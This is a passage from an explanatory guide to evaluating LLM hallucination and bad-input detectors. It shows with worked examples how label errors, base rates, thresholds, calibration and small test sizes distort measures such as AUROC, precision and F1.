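The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so both would probably make fewer mistakes on a random sample. On this sample, they identified the same number of wrong answers, but ROUGE marked four times as many correct answers as wrong than the judge did. Four other automatic measures, including some that compare meanings instead of words, were no better than ROUGE as substitutes for the judge. When the models answered without seeing examples first, ROUGE's scores matched the judge's labels more closely, on average, than the scores of any of the other four.

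### What new labels did to published detectors

Janiak and colleagues then scored six detectors against both sets of labels, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three sets of questions. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words on average, had the largest drop in AUROC when the judge's labels replaced the ROUGE labels. On Mistral's answers to the search questions, its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584.

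The paper reports this as a drop of "up to 45.9%", which is the largest drop in 36 comparisons and is calculated by dividing the fall by the lower score. As a percentage of the starting score of 0.852, the fall is 31%. Across all 36 comparisons, AUROC fell by about 0.07 on average, and it rose in 8 of them. The new labels came from GPT-4o-mini, whose labels people had checked only on the 200 answers described above.

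In the case with the largest fall, the ROUGE labels were closely related to answer length. ROUGE labelled only 7.8% of Mistral's answers to those questions as correct, while the judge labelled 39.0% as correct. With ROUGE labels, counting the words in an answer gave an AUROC of 0.934, higher than any of the six detectors. With the judge's labels, the word count's AUROC was 0.634. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, which added no information, AUROC with ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

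The detectors' ranking also changed. On the same answers, semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between repeated answers, ranked fourth of the six with ROUGE labels and first with the judge's labels.

Answer length remained a strong baseline even with the judge's labels. In runs where the models first saw five sample answers, the average length of several replies to the same question had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, and only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732. For Llama, average length scored 0.721, and four of the six detectors did better. Part of the link between length and errors may be real, since asking a model for longer answers lowered its accuracy from 70% to 60%, perhaps because a longer answer has more room for mistakes. But a judge that was more likely to mark correct answers as wrong when they were long would produce the same pattern, and 200 human labels from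 one model's answers are not enough to rule that out.

### Picking the labels that suit a detector

Researchers can change the result of an evaluation by choosing a different labelling method. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an uncertainty measure can gain from this choice. It ranked 14 measures on several combinations of model and question set, first against an average over several LLM judges, then against whichever labelling method favoured each measure most.

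| Measure | Top-three rate, average of judges | Top-three rate, most favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |

A measure ranked at random among 14 would finish in the top three 21% of the time. Changing the labels therefore moves perplexity from below that rate to twice that rate, even though its scores stay the same. Thirteen of the 14 measures gained from favourable labels. Evaluators can prevent this by choosing the labelling method before running any detector.

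Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using several judges with different models and prompts, computing the AUROC against each judge's labels, and averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC could reach 0.04, enough to move a result by about 0.08 in either direction. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than ten brought little further benefit.

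The standard deviation halved because the paper resampled the judges' results as if they were independent, and the average of four independent values always has half the standard deviation of one. Averaging evens out differences between judges but does not correct mistakes they all make, such as trusting a wrong reference answer.

### The arithmetic of random label errors

Suppose a detector's true AUROC is *A*, and some labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to its scores. Let *u* be the share of labelled positives that really are positive, and *v* the share of labelled controls that really are controls. AUROC compares a random labelled positive with a random labelled control. Either one may really be a positive or a control, so there are four possible pairs.

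| The labelled positive is really a | The labelled control is really a | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | control | *uv* | *A* |
| control | control | (1 − *u*)*v* | 0.5 |
| positive | positive | *u*(1 − *v*) | 0.5 |
| control | positive | (1 − *u*)(1 − *v*) | 1 − *A* |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

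measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*A* − 0.5)(*u* + *v* − 1)

If half the cases are positive and a share *p* of all labels is wrong at random, then *u* and *v* both equal 1 − *p*. The formula becomes *A*(1 − 2*p*) + *p*, which is the version that Ielanskyi and colleagues derive. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.78.

The same error rate lowers the measured AUROC far more when positives are rare. If 50 of 1,000 questions are positive and annotators again mislabel 10% of each group, they correctly label 45 positives and wrongly label 95 controls as positive, so *u* is 45/140, or 0.32. They label 860 cases as controls, of which 855 really are, so *v* is 0.99. The measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.316, or about 0.61, which makes a good detector look barely useful.

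Almost all of that damage comes from the 95 controls labelled as positive. If the annotators had made only those errors, the measured AUROC would be 0.62. If they had only missed the 5 positives, it would be 0.85. When positives are rare, the most useful check is therefore to recheck every case labelled as positive.

Random labelling errors pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough cases the best detector still ranks first.

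### Errors that change the winner

The errors in ROUGE labels cannot be random. In the human study, ROUGE made many more mistakes than the judge. If its mistakes were random, AUROC would have been closer to 0.5 with ROUGE labels than with the judge's labels, but in most comparisons it was further from 0.5.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Golinski and colleagues, 2025) explains that a bias shared by the detector and the labelling method, such as a tendency to mark long answers as bad, consistently shifts the measured AUROC and can favour some detectors over others. Adding test cases doesn't remove the shift, because the new labels have the same bias.

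This can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a test has 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, and half of each group are long. One detector flags every long answer, so it does no better than chance. A better one flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, whatever their length. The labelling method marks all the wrong answers as wrong, but also the 50 long right ones. For a detector that only flags or doesn't flag, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

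| Detector | Sensitivity, true labels | Specificity, true labels | AUROC, true labels | Sensitivity, biased labels | Specificity, biased labels | AUROC, biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags long answers | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 67% | 100% | 0.83 |
| Flags errors | 70% | 80% | 0.75 | 53% | 80% | 0.67 |

The useless detector wins by 0.16. Its false alarms fall on exactly the answers that the labels wrongly condemn, so they count as successes.

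Length is the easiest shared bias to notice, but not the only possible one. Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary or writing style could also bias both the labels and the detector's scores when a language model judges the answers and the detector uses a confidence that the model states in words.

The company would run into this problem if it used the same language model as both detector and judge. Suppose its logs contain 100 conflicts, 30 of them too subtle for the model to detect, and the detector catches 63 of the other 70. The judge labels the 30 subtle conflicts as controls, so the measured sensitivity is 63/70, or 90%, when the true figure is 63%. A judge from another company helps only if it detects conflicts that the detector's model misses.

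### Labelling the company's cases

The company's developers labelled their 20 scenarios themselves. If the new travel policy turned out to replace the old one, the travel scenario would really be a control. The detector flagged it, so correcting that one label would lower accuracy from 95% to 90%.

To avoid this, the company should write down its definitions with borderline examples, then have at least two people label every case independently. The labelers should see the same texts as the detector, but not its score, each other's labels or the verdict the writer of the case intended. Flaws planted on purpose need this check as much as collected ones do.

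The company should then report how often the annotators agreed, using kappa as well as the raw percentage:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people label 200 questions from the logs. Both mark the same 10 questions as positive and the same 170 as controls, and each marks 10 more as positive that the other marks as controls. They agree on 90% of the questions. But each marks 10% as positive, so chance would produce 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% agreement, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Of the 30 questions that at least one of them marked as positive, they agreed on only 10. The definitions need work before anybody scores a detector against these labels.

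A third person can settle many disagreements, especially those that come from a careless reading. Some will remain, such as the question about the hotel limit for "major cities". These cases should get a third label, "disputed", instead of being decided by majority vote. Suppose 12 of 200 cases are disputed and the detector is right on 170 of the other 188, or 90%. Counting every disputed case against the detector gives 85%, and counting them all in its favour gives 91%. Publishing that range shows readers how much the result depends on the disputed cases.

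If the company has too many cases for people to label, it can use an LLM judge, as long as people label a random sample of the same cases to check it. A judge that does well on one kind of task may do badly on another. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested judges on writing tasks whose rules a program can check exactly. Comparing an answer with a reference text is misleading on these tasks, because two texts can both follow the rules and have nothing else in common. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, ranked the uncertainty measures even roughly as the exact check did. A judge that the company has tested on missing facts therefore still needs a separate test on conflicts.

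One overall agreement figure is not enough to show how a judge's errors affect the results. The judge in AbstentionBench was right 88% of the time. If its errors were random and the classes balanced, they would lower a true AUROC of 0.85 to 0.77, but we can't tell from the 88% whether they were random. In the human study by Janiak and colleagues, the judge was right on 173 of the 200 answers, or 86.5%, and 24 of its 27 mistakes were correct answers that it marked wrong. The company should report the judge's error rate separately for actual positives and actual controls. Within each group, it should also compare the judge's error rate on cases the detector flagged with its error rate on the rest. A clear difference means the judge and the detector share a bias.

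Disagreement between judges can also help people find bad labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues read the 15 questions in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, on which their judges disagreed most, and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. One question is what kodkods, margays and caracals are types of, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at", with the "c" of "cat" missing. The company can send its annotators every case on which its judges disagree, and a random sample of the cases on which they agree, because judges can agree on a wrong label.

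## Measures, thresholds and base rates

Even with correct labels, a test result can differ greatly from what users experience. Half of the company's test scenarios are bad inputs. If bad inputs are much rarer among the questions staff ask, a far smaller share of the detector's flags will be correct than in the test.

### Why precision falls when bad inputs are rare

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.90, and staff ask 10,000 questions.

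| Base rate | Bad inputs | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 990 | 8% |

The detector is equally good in every row. It always flags 10% of the sound questions, but at a base rate of 1% there are 99 sound questions for every bad one, so reviewers get 11 false alarms for each correct flag. With *b* for the base rate, the formula is

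precision = sensitivity × *b* / [sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)]

For half the flags to be correct, the two terms in the denominator must be equal. At a base rate of 1%, this detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% instead of 10%.

Ignoring *b* is called the base-rate fallacy. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) applies this to datasets made up of inputs that a detector flagged. At a base rate of 1%, if the company saved the questions this detector flagged in a collection of bad inputs, 92% of the collection would be sound questions.

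Tests with similar numbers of positives and controls hide the problem. The conflict detector in *ConflictScore* has a sensitivity of 90.1% and a specificity of 97.7%. Its precision is 98% on its own benchmark, where 56% of cases are conflicts. If only 1% of cases were conflicts, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 28%. A balanced test is an efficient way to measure sensitivity and specificity because it contains plenty of both kinds of case, but the company has to recompute precision for its own base rate. It can estimate that rate from a labelled sample of its logs. In the earlier example, an estimated 700 of 10,000 logged questions, or 7%, were bad inputs.

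In *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, experts found 20 hallucinations in 1,161 authentic reviews, a base rate of 1.7%. A detector fine-tuned from the open model Qwen3-32B caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, so its precision was 7%. Claude Opus 4.7, with only a prompt, caught 17 and had a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, or about 3 false alarms, so its precision was about 85%.

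*HalluPeer* presents the fine-tuned detector as a useful first screen, and it lets editors skip checking three quarters of the reviews. But editors have to make about 250 more checks than with Claude to find three more hallucinations. That may be worthwhile in a fraud investigation but is probably too much for routine screening.

### What each measure hides

| Measure | What it measures | What it hides | Decision it suits |
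|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | Whether the errors are misses or false alarms | Comparing detectors when both errors cost the same and the test has a realistic base rate |
| F1 | Balance of precision and recall at one threshold | Which of the two is low, and how many sound cases the detector left alone | Rough comparison on a single dataset |
| AUROC | How well the scores rank positives above controls | Performance at the threshold in use, and the base rate | Choosing which detectors to develop further |
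| Precision–recall curve | Precision at each level of recall | What precision would be at another base rate | Deciding how much review work a given recall is worth |
| Risk–coverage curve | Error rate among the answers shown, for each share of answers shown | How serious the remaining errors are | Deciding how many answers to withhold |

Accuracy is the most misleading of these measures when positives are rare. On the authentic peer reviews, a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate, while the fine-tuned detector that caught every hallucination was 78% accurate.

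Swapping a detector's precision and recall doesn't change its F1. *HalluDetect* (2025) tested detectors on human-labelled replies from a legal chatbot. LettuceDetect had a recall of 97% and a precision of 31%, for an F1 of 0.46. Many of its false alarms were on the chatbot's suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks. A detector with a recall of 31% and a precision of 97% would have the same F1, but it would miss more than two thirds of the hallucinations, and only 3% of its alarms would be false.

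F1 also doesn't count sound cases that are correctly left unflagged, which can favour detectors that flag a lot. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, includes a set chosen to be hard for them. On that set, the detector EFFORT came second by F1 despite flagging 59% of the real photographs. The detector with the highest AUROC, 0.92, came fifth by F1.

### A high AUROC with no useful threshold

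Recent benchmarks such as *OpenHalDet* (2026) and *HalluScan* (2026) use AUROC as their main measure. Unlike F1, AUROC doesn't change with the share of positives in the test set. But it averages sensitivity over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, and most of that range is of no use to a product.

Suppose the company can tolerate false alarms on 1% of sound questions and is choosing between two detectors. Detector A scores 5% of the sound questions above every bad input, perhaps because their passages list several amounts of money, and scores the rest below every bad input. Detector B scores 80% of the bad inputs above every sound question, but can't tell the other 20% from sound questions at all.

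| | AUROC | Sensitivity at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.95 | 0% |
| Detector B | 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90 | 80% |

Detector A catches nothing until the threshold is low enough to flag 5% of the sound questions. It has the better AUROC because it catches everything at false-alarm rates above 5%, but the company can't use those rates. Anyone who knows what false-alarm rate is acceptable for a product should therefore report the sensitivity at that rate.

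Detectors with a good AUROC often have poor precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for AI agents under an attacker's control. One had an AUROC of 0.879. When its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks and 2% of cases were attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each attack caught. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%.

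The study also found that precision depends on how hard the test's controls are. At the same 2% base rate, the detector's precision was 11.7% when all the controls were ordinary, 7.6% when 27% of them were hard, and 3.9% when all of them were hard. If the company measures specificity on simple handbook questions, the formula will therefore overestimate precision, even with the right base rate.

### Precision–recall and risk–coverage curves

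A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall as the detector's threshold falls. The area under it (AUPRC or PR-AUC) is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A detector that gives every case the same score has an AUPRC equal to the base rate, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without the base rate. For example, an AUPRC of 0.50 is no better than chance when half the cases are positive, but very good when only 1% are.

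*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) describes a detector for the exact token at which a hallucination begins. Only 2.4% of tokens in its main dataset begin a hallucination, so the AUPRC expected by chance is 0.024. The detector's AUPRC was 0.362, 15 times as high. That is strong evidence of a real signal, but averaged over levels of recall, nearly two thirds of the flags were wrong.

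A risk–coverage curve is more useful when a flag makes the assistant withhold its answer. Coverage is the share of answers that users still see, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a detector ranks ten answers from least to most suspicious, and the fifth, eighth and tenth are wrong.

| Answers withheld | Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
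| 1 | 90% | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| 3 | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| 6 | 40% | 0 of 4 | 0% |

A manager can use this table to decide how many answers to withhold. Withholding three roughly halves the error rate but loses one right answer, and withholding six eliminates the errors but loses three right answers.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, summarise the same kind of curve, drawn with the quality of the remaining answers instead of their error rate, as a prediction–rejection ratio:

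PRR = (AUC of the detector − AUC of random withholding) / (AUC of perfect withholding − AUC of random withholding)

AUC here is the area under the quality curve, which in the example is the share of correct answers averaged over the ten possible levels of coverage. It is 0.872 for the detector, 0.700 for random withholding and 0.935 for a perfect detector. The PRR is therefore (0.872 − 0.700)/(0.935 − 0.700) = 0.73, so the detector achieves 73% of the possible improvement over random withholding. Like AUROC, the PRR averages over settings that the company would never choose, such as withholding nine answers in ten.

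### Choosing a threshold from the costs

*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), which tests AI systems that describe images of the gut, points out that clinical use needs one fixed threshold. It prefers one that catches 80% of hallucinations, because a clinician reviews every flag and a needless check does less harm than a miss. Precision also depends on the base rate, so AUROCs above 0.79 aren't enough to support the paper's expectation that its best detector will have acceptable precision. The agent detector with 7.6% precision had a higher AUROC and the same 80% target.

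A company can make this choice explicit by putting a price on each error. The expected cost per question is

cost = *b* × (1 − sensitivity) × *C*_miss + (1 − *b*) × (1 − specificity) × *C*_alarm

Suppose a miss costs the company €50 more than a correct flag, because somebody acts on a wrong answer, and a false alarm costs €2 of a reviewer's time. The table gives the total cost for 10,000 questions.

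| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Cost at a 5% base rate | Cost at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 30% | €6,950 | €6,190 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10% | €4,400 | €2,480 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 2% | €7,880 | €1,896 |
| No detector | 0% | 0% | €25,000 | €5,000 |

The best threshold is 0.5 at the higher base rate and 0.7 at the lower one. At a base rate of 1%, the lowest threshold is worse than having no detector. The prices are guesses, but writing them down lets other people dispute them and lets the company check whether the best threshold changes if a miss costs €20 or €200.

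Developers should choose the threshold on the development set, then, without changing it, report sensitivity, specificity and precision on the final test set. The detector may still miss its target there. In the study of hijacked agents, the detector with an AUROC of 0.936 had a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks but caught 68% of those in the test. *REALIS* includes a worse case, an image detector with an AUROC of 0.81 that caught only 12% of generated images on the hard set. It ranked the images fairly well, but nearly all of them, real and generated, scored below its threshold.

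### Thresholds set on the wrong data

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how well thresholds carry over from one kind of question to another. They took 19 methods of estimating a model's uncertainty and set each method's threshold on 500 labelled answers to reach a target recall. They then measured the recall on 1,000 other answers. They repeated this for targets from 0% to 100% and averaged the gaps:

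average recall error = average of |target recall − recall on the test|

The results below are for Llama 3 8B. The test questions were always trivia, and only the questions used to set the threshold changed.

| Method | Threshold set on trivia | Threshold set on Google searches | Threshold set on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (disagreement between answers) | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
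| Average token probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| P(True) (the model judges its own answer) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| INSIDE (internal activations) | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

Bakman and colleagues conclude that most methods are highly sensitive to the threshold when the calibration data differ from the test data. On trivia questions, 17 of the 19 methods were within 5 percentage points of the target on average when the threshold was set using other trivia questions. When it was set using maths problems, 15 were off by more than 10 points. INSIDE was off by almost 30 points, so a threshold meant to catch 60% of errors might catch about 30% or 90%.

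Thresholds are less far off when they are set on similar questions, though. With thresholds from Google searches, which are factual questions like the trivia, only 4 of the 19 methods were off by more than 0.10. Few people would set the threshold for a trivia assistant on maths problems, so the last column is close to a worst case. The company's hand-written scenarios probably differ from real staff questions by less than maths differs from trivia, but the company would have to label some of its logs to find out by how much. The average error also measures only recall, so it doesn't show how many extra false alarms a misplaced threshold causes.

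### Hallucination rates and their denominators

Published hallucination rates are a tempting source for the base rate, but they often have a different denominator. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 hard factual questions for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Models answer without documents or tools, and their instructions are to answer only if confident. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

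incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Correct answers don't appear in the formula. The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give the correct answer.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are false. For example, a model with the same rate that answered 90% of questions correctly (an invented figure) would give wrong answers to 59% of the other 10%, or about 6% of all questions.

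Real accuracy on this benchmark is lower. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, at 79%. Its net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect) is 67, so it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had less than half that hallucination rate, 26%, on the original version. But its accuracy was only 16%, so it answered 22% of all questions wrongly, almost twice the share that Claude Fable 5.2 did.

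Evaluating an output detector requires another figure, the share of wrong answers among those a model actually gives. The table shows estimates of this share for three models on the current version, ignoring partially correct answers. The two Gemini results come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last column shows the result of applying the detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90.

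| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Detector's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% | 58% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% | 42% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 28% |

The same detector would be right about 58% of its flags on one model and 28% on another. Google released Argon and Carbon about a month apart, so a company that upgraded from one to the other would have seen its base rate nearly double without changing the detector. In practice, sensitivity and specificity may change too, because a new model makes different mistakes. A company should therefore label a fresh sample of answers after each model upgrade, then recompute precision and reconsider the threshold. Model upgrades matter less for an input detector, because most bad inputs are bad for every model.

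These percentages are not base rates for a document assistant, because the questions are deliberately hard and the models have no documents. The choice of questions alone can change the rate a lot. Argon's hallucination rate was 4% on the current question set, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports 15% on the earlier one.

The base rate can also vary within one assistant. Agnimo and colleagues found hallucinations in 27% of the shortest fifth of Llama 2 13B's answers on RAGTruth and in 85% of the longest fifth. A detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 on both groups would have a precision of 77% on the short answers and 98% on the long ones.

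### When the score has to be a probability

Detection requires only that bad cases get higher scores than sound ones. Calibration means that the scores are also correct as probabilities, so that of all the cases scored 80%, 80% really are bad. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which *HalluScan* computes by sorting cases into ten bins according to their scores:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |share of the bin that is bad − average score in the bin|

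A detector can be well calibrated without separating bad cases from sound ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose 5% of cases are bad. A detector that gives every case a score of 0.05 has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it ranks no case above another. A detector that gives every bad case 0.51 and every sound case 0.49 has an AUROC of 1.0 but an ECE of 0.49.

Calibration matters if the assistant tells employees that an answer is "80% likely to be wrong", or if the company adds up the scores to estimate the number of errors. A detector doesn't need it if it only sorts a queue for reviewers or flags cases above a threshold that the developers chose on labelled data. A calibrated score also lets the developers calculate the threshold from the costs alone. Flagging is worthwhile when the score exceeds *C*_alarm/(*C*_alarm + *C*_miss), which is 2/52, or about 4%, at the prices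 above.

A detector calibrated on a balanced test set, where half the inputs are bad, will overstate the risk wherever bad inputs are rarer. On the test set, a calibrated score of 80% means there are 4 bad inputs for every sound one at that score. At a base rate of 5%, there are 19 sound inputs for every bad one overall. If nothing else changes, the ratio at that score becomes 4 bad inputs to 19 sound ones, so only about 17% of inputs scored 80% are bad.

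## Sample size: what a small test can and cannot show

The company's test had 20 scenarios, so each one is worth five percentage points, and a less accurate detector could have scored 95% by luck. A detector that is really 85% accurate would get at least 19 of 20 scenarios right 18% of the time, and one that is 80% accurate would do so 7% of the time.

A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty from this kind of luck as a range. If the test were repeated on many new samples, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. This assumes that the cases are independent random draws from the inputs the figure describes. The interval therefore doesn't account for bias from hand-picking cases, and writing more scenarios the same way would not remove that bias.

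### Intervals for the company's figures

For a share of cases, such as accuracy or sensitivity, a good choice is the Wilson interval. If the detector gets a share *p* of *n* cases right, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval is centered on the score the detector would get with about two more right verdicts and two more wrong ones. For 19 right out of 20, the center is 88% and the interval runs from 76% to 99%.

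| Figure | Count | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19/20 | 95% | 76–99% |
| Sensitivity | 9/10 | 90% | 60–98% |
| Specificity | 10/10 | 100% | 72–100% |
| Sensitivity to missing facts | 5/5 | 100% | 57–100% |
| Sensitivity to conflicts | 4/5 | 80% | 38–96% |

The test can't show whether the detector catches or misses most conflicts. It also can't show that conflicts are harder to detect than missing facts, because the two intervals overlap almost entirely and the difference is a single case.

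The company's 10 controls are compatible with a specificity anywhere from 72% to 100%, a range that matters most to the people who review the flags. At a base rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 90%, every flag is correct if specificity is 100%. If specificity is 72%, precision falls to 15%, or about six false alarms for each correct flag.

### Where the textbook formula breaks down

Most introductory courses teach a simpler interval, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent measurements approximately follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). For 19 out of 20, this formula gives 85% to 105%. If the detector had got all 20 right, *p*(1 − *p*) would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%, showing no uncertainty after only 20 cases. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 is 84% to 100%.

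Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of how well language models use tools. To measure how often the intervals fail in general, they then simulated tests whose true accuracy they knew. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases), 80,000 in all. For every test set they computed several kinds of interval and checked whether each contained the true accuracy.

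The textbook intervals were too narrow, and much too narrow on the smallest tests. Even with 100 cases, the "95%" interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test cases and measures how much the score varies, also did poorly. When a detector gets 20 out of 20 right, every new sample also consists entirely of right verdicts, so the bootstrap interval has zero width too.

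Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method initially treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *s* right verdicts in *n* cases, the distribution becomes Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*), and the interval is its middle 95%. For 19 right out of 20, this also gives 76% to 99%.

The Bayesian method also works for measures that aren't simple proportions, such as F1. The company's detector had 9 correct flags, no false alarms and one miss, so its F1 is 0.95. A standard approximation based on the central limit theorem gives an interval of 0.84 to 1.05, while the Bayesian method gives 0.68 to 0.97.

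Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), recommends the central limit theorem and the ± 1.96 formula. That seems to contradict the advice here, but the post is written for tests with hundreds or thousands of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the theorem for thousands of cases. The table shows how the disagreement shrinks as the number of cases grows, for a detector that gets 95% of its cases right.

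| Cases | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85.4–104.6% | 76.4–99.1% |
| 100 | 90.7–99.3% | 88.8–97.8% |
| 200 | 92.0–98.0% | 91.0–97.3% |
| 1,000 | 93.6–96.4% | 93.5–96.2% |

With 1,000 cases, the choice between the Wilson interval and the textbook formula makes no practical difference. With 100, it moves the lower end of the interval by two points, and with 20, by nine. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't give an exact size at which the textbook formula becomes safe, because that depends on the data. A detector with very few errors needs a larger test before the two intervals agree. Since the Wilson interval is no worse on large tests, the simplest policy is to always use it.

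The textbook formula did even worse in a later simulation by Arawjo (2026), reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. Its "95%" interval contained the true value 69% of the time with 15 cases, 80% with 30 and 91% with 100, while the Wilson interval stayed close to 95% throughout. More than half of the true rates in this simulation were at most 10% or at least 90%, where the textbook formula is weakest and where most people hope their detector will be. On small samples from real benchmark results, the formula did better, at 85%, 91% and 95%. Arawjo's software, evalstats, chooses a suitable interval automatically and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases, so it would give results for the company's 20 scenarios together but not for its 10 positives or 10 controls separately.

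### When the test finds no errors

The detector raised no false alarms on 10 controls. By the rule of three, if a test of *n* cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

The rule comes from calculating how high the error rate must be for an error-free test to be unlikely. If the error rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

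| Cases without an error | Exact upper limit | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The limits are slightly tighter than Wilson's because they put the whole 5% risk of being wrong on one side.

When the base rate is low, a test needs many controls. In the earlier example with a 1% base rate, half of the flags were correct only if the false-alarm rate was about 0.9%. Under the rule, the company would need about 330 controls without a single false alarm to show that the rate is that low. One false alarm would raise the upper limit from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would then need more than 500 controls.

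To show with 95% confidence that a detector's sensitivity is above 90%, a test needs at least 29 positive cases if the detector misses none, or 46 if it misses one.

### How uncertain an AUROC is

With 25 positives and 25 controls, an AUROC is computed from 625 pairwise comparisons, but they are not independent, because one badly scored positive can make all 25 of its comparisons wrong.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured value and the true one. For an AUROC of *A* with *n*₁ positives and *n*₀ controls, it is

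SE = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)}

*Q*₁ is the chance that two random positives both score higher than one random control, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one random positive scores higher than both of two random controls. Evaluators can calculate both from the data, or use the approximations *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*), which assume a particular shape for the distribution of scores.

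With *A* = 0.85 and 25 cases of each kind, *Q*₁ is 0.739, *Q*₂ is 0.781, and the standard error is 0.056. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of *A*, is 0.74 to 0.96, so the detector could be mediocre or excellent. With 100 cases of each kind, the interval would be 0.80 to 0.90.

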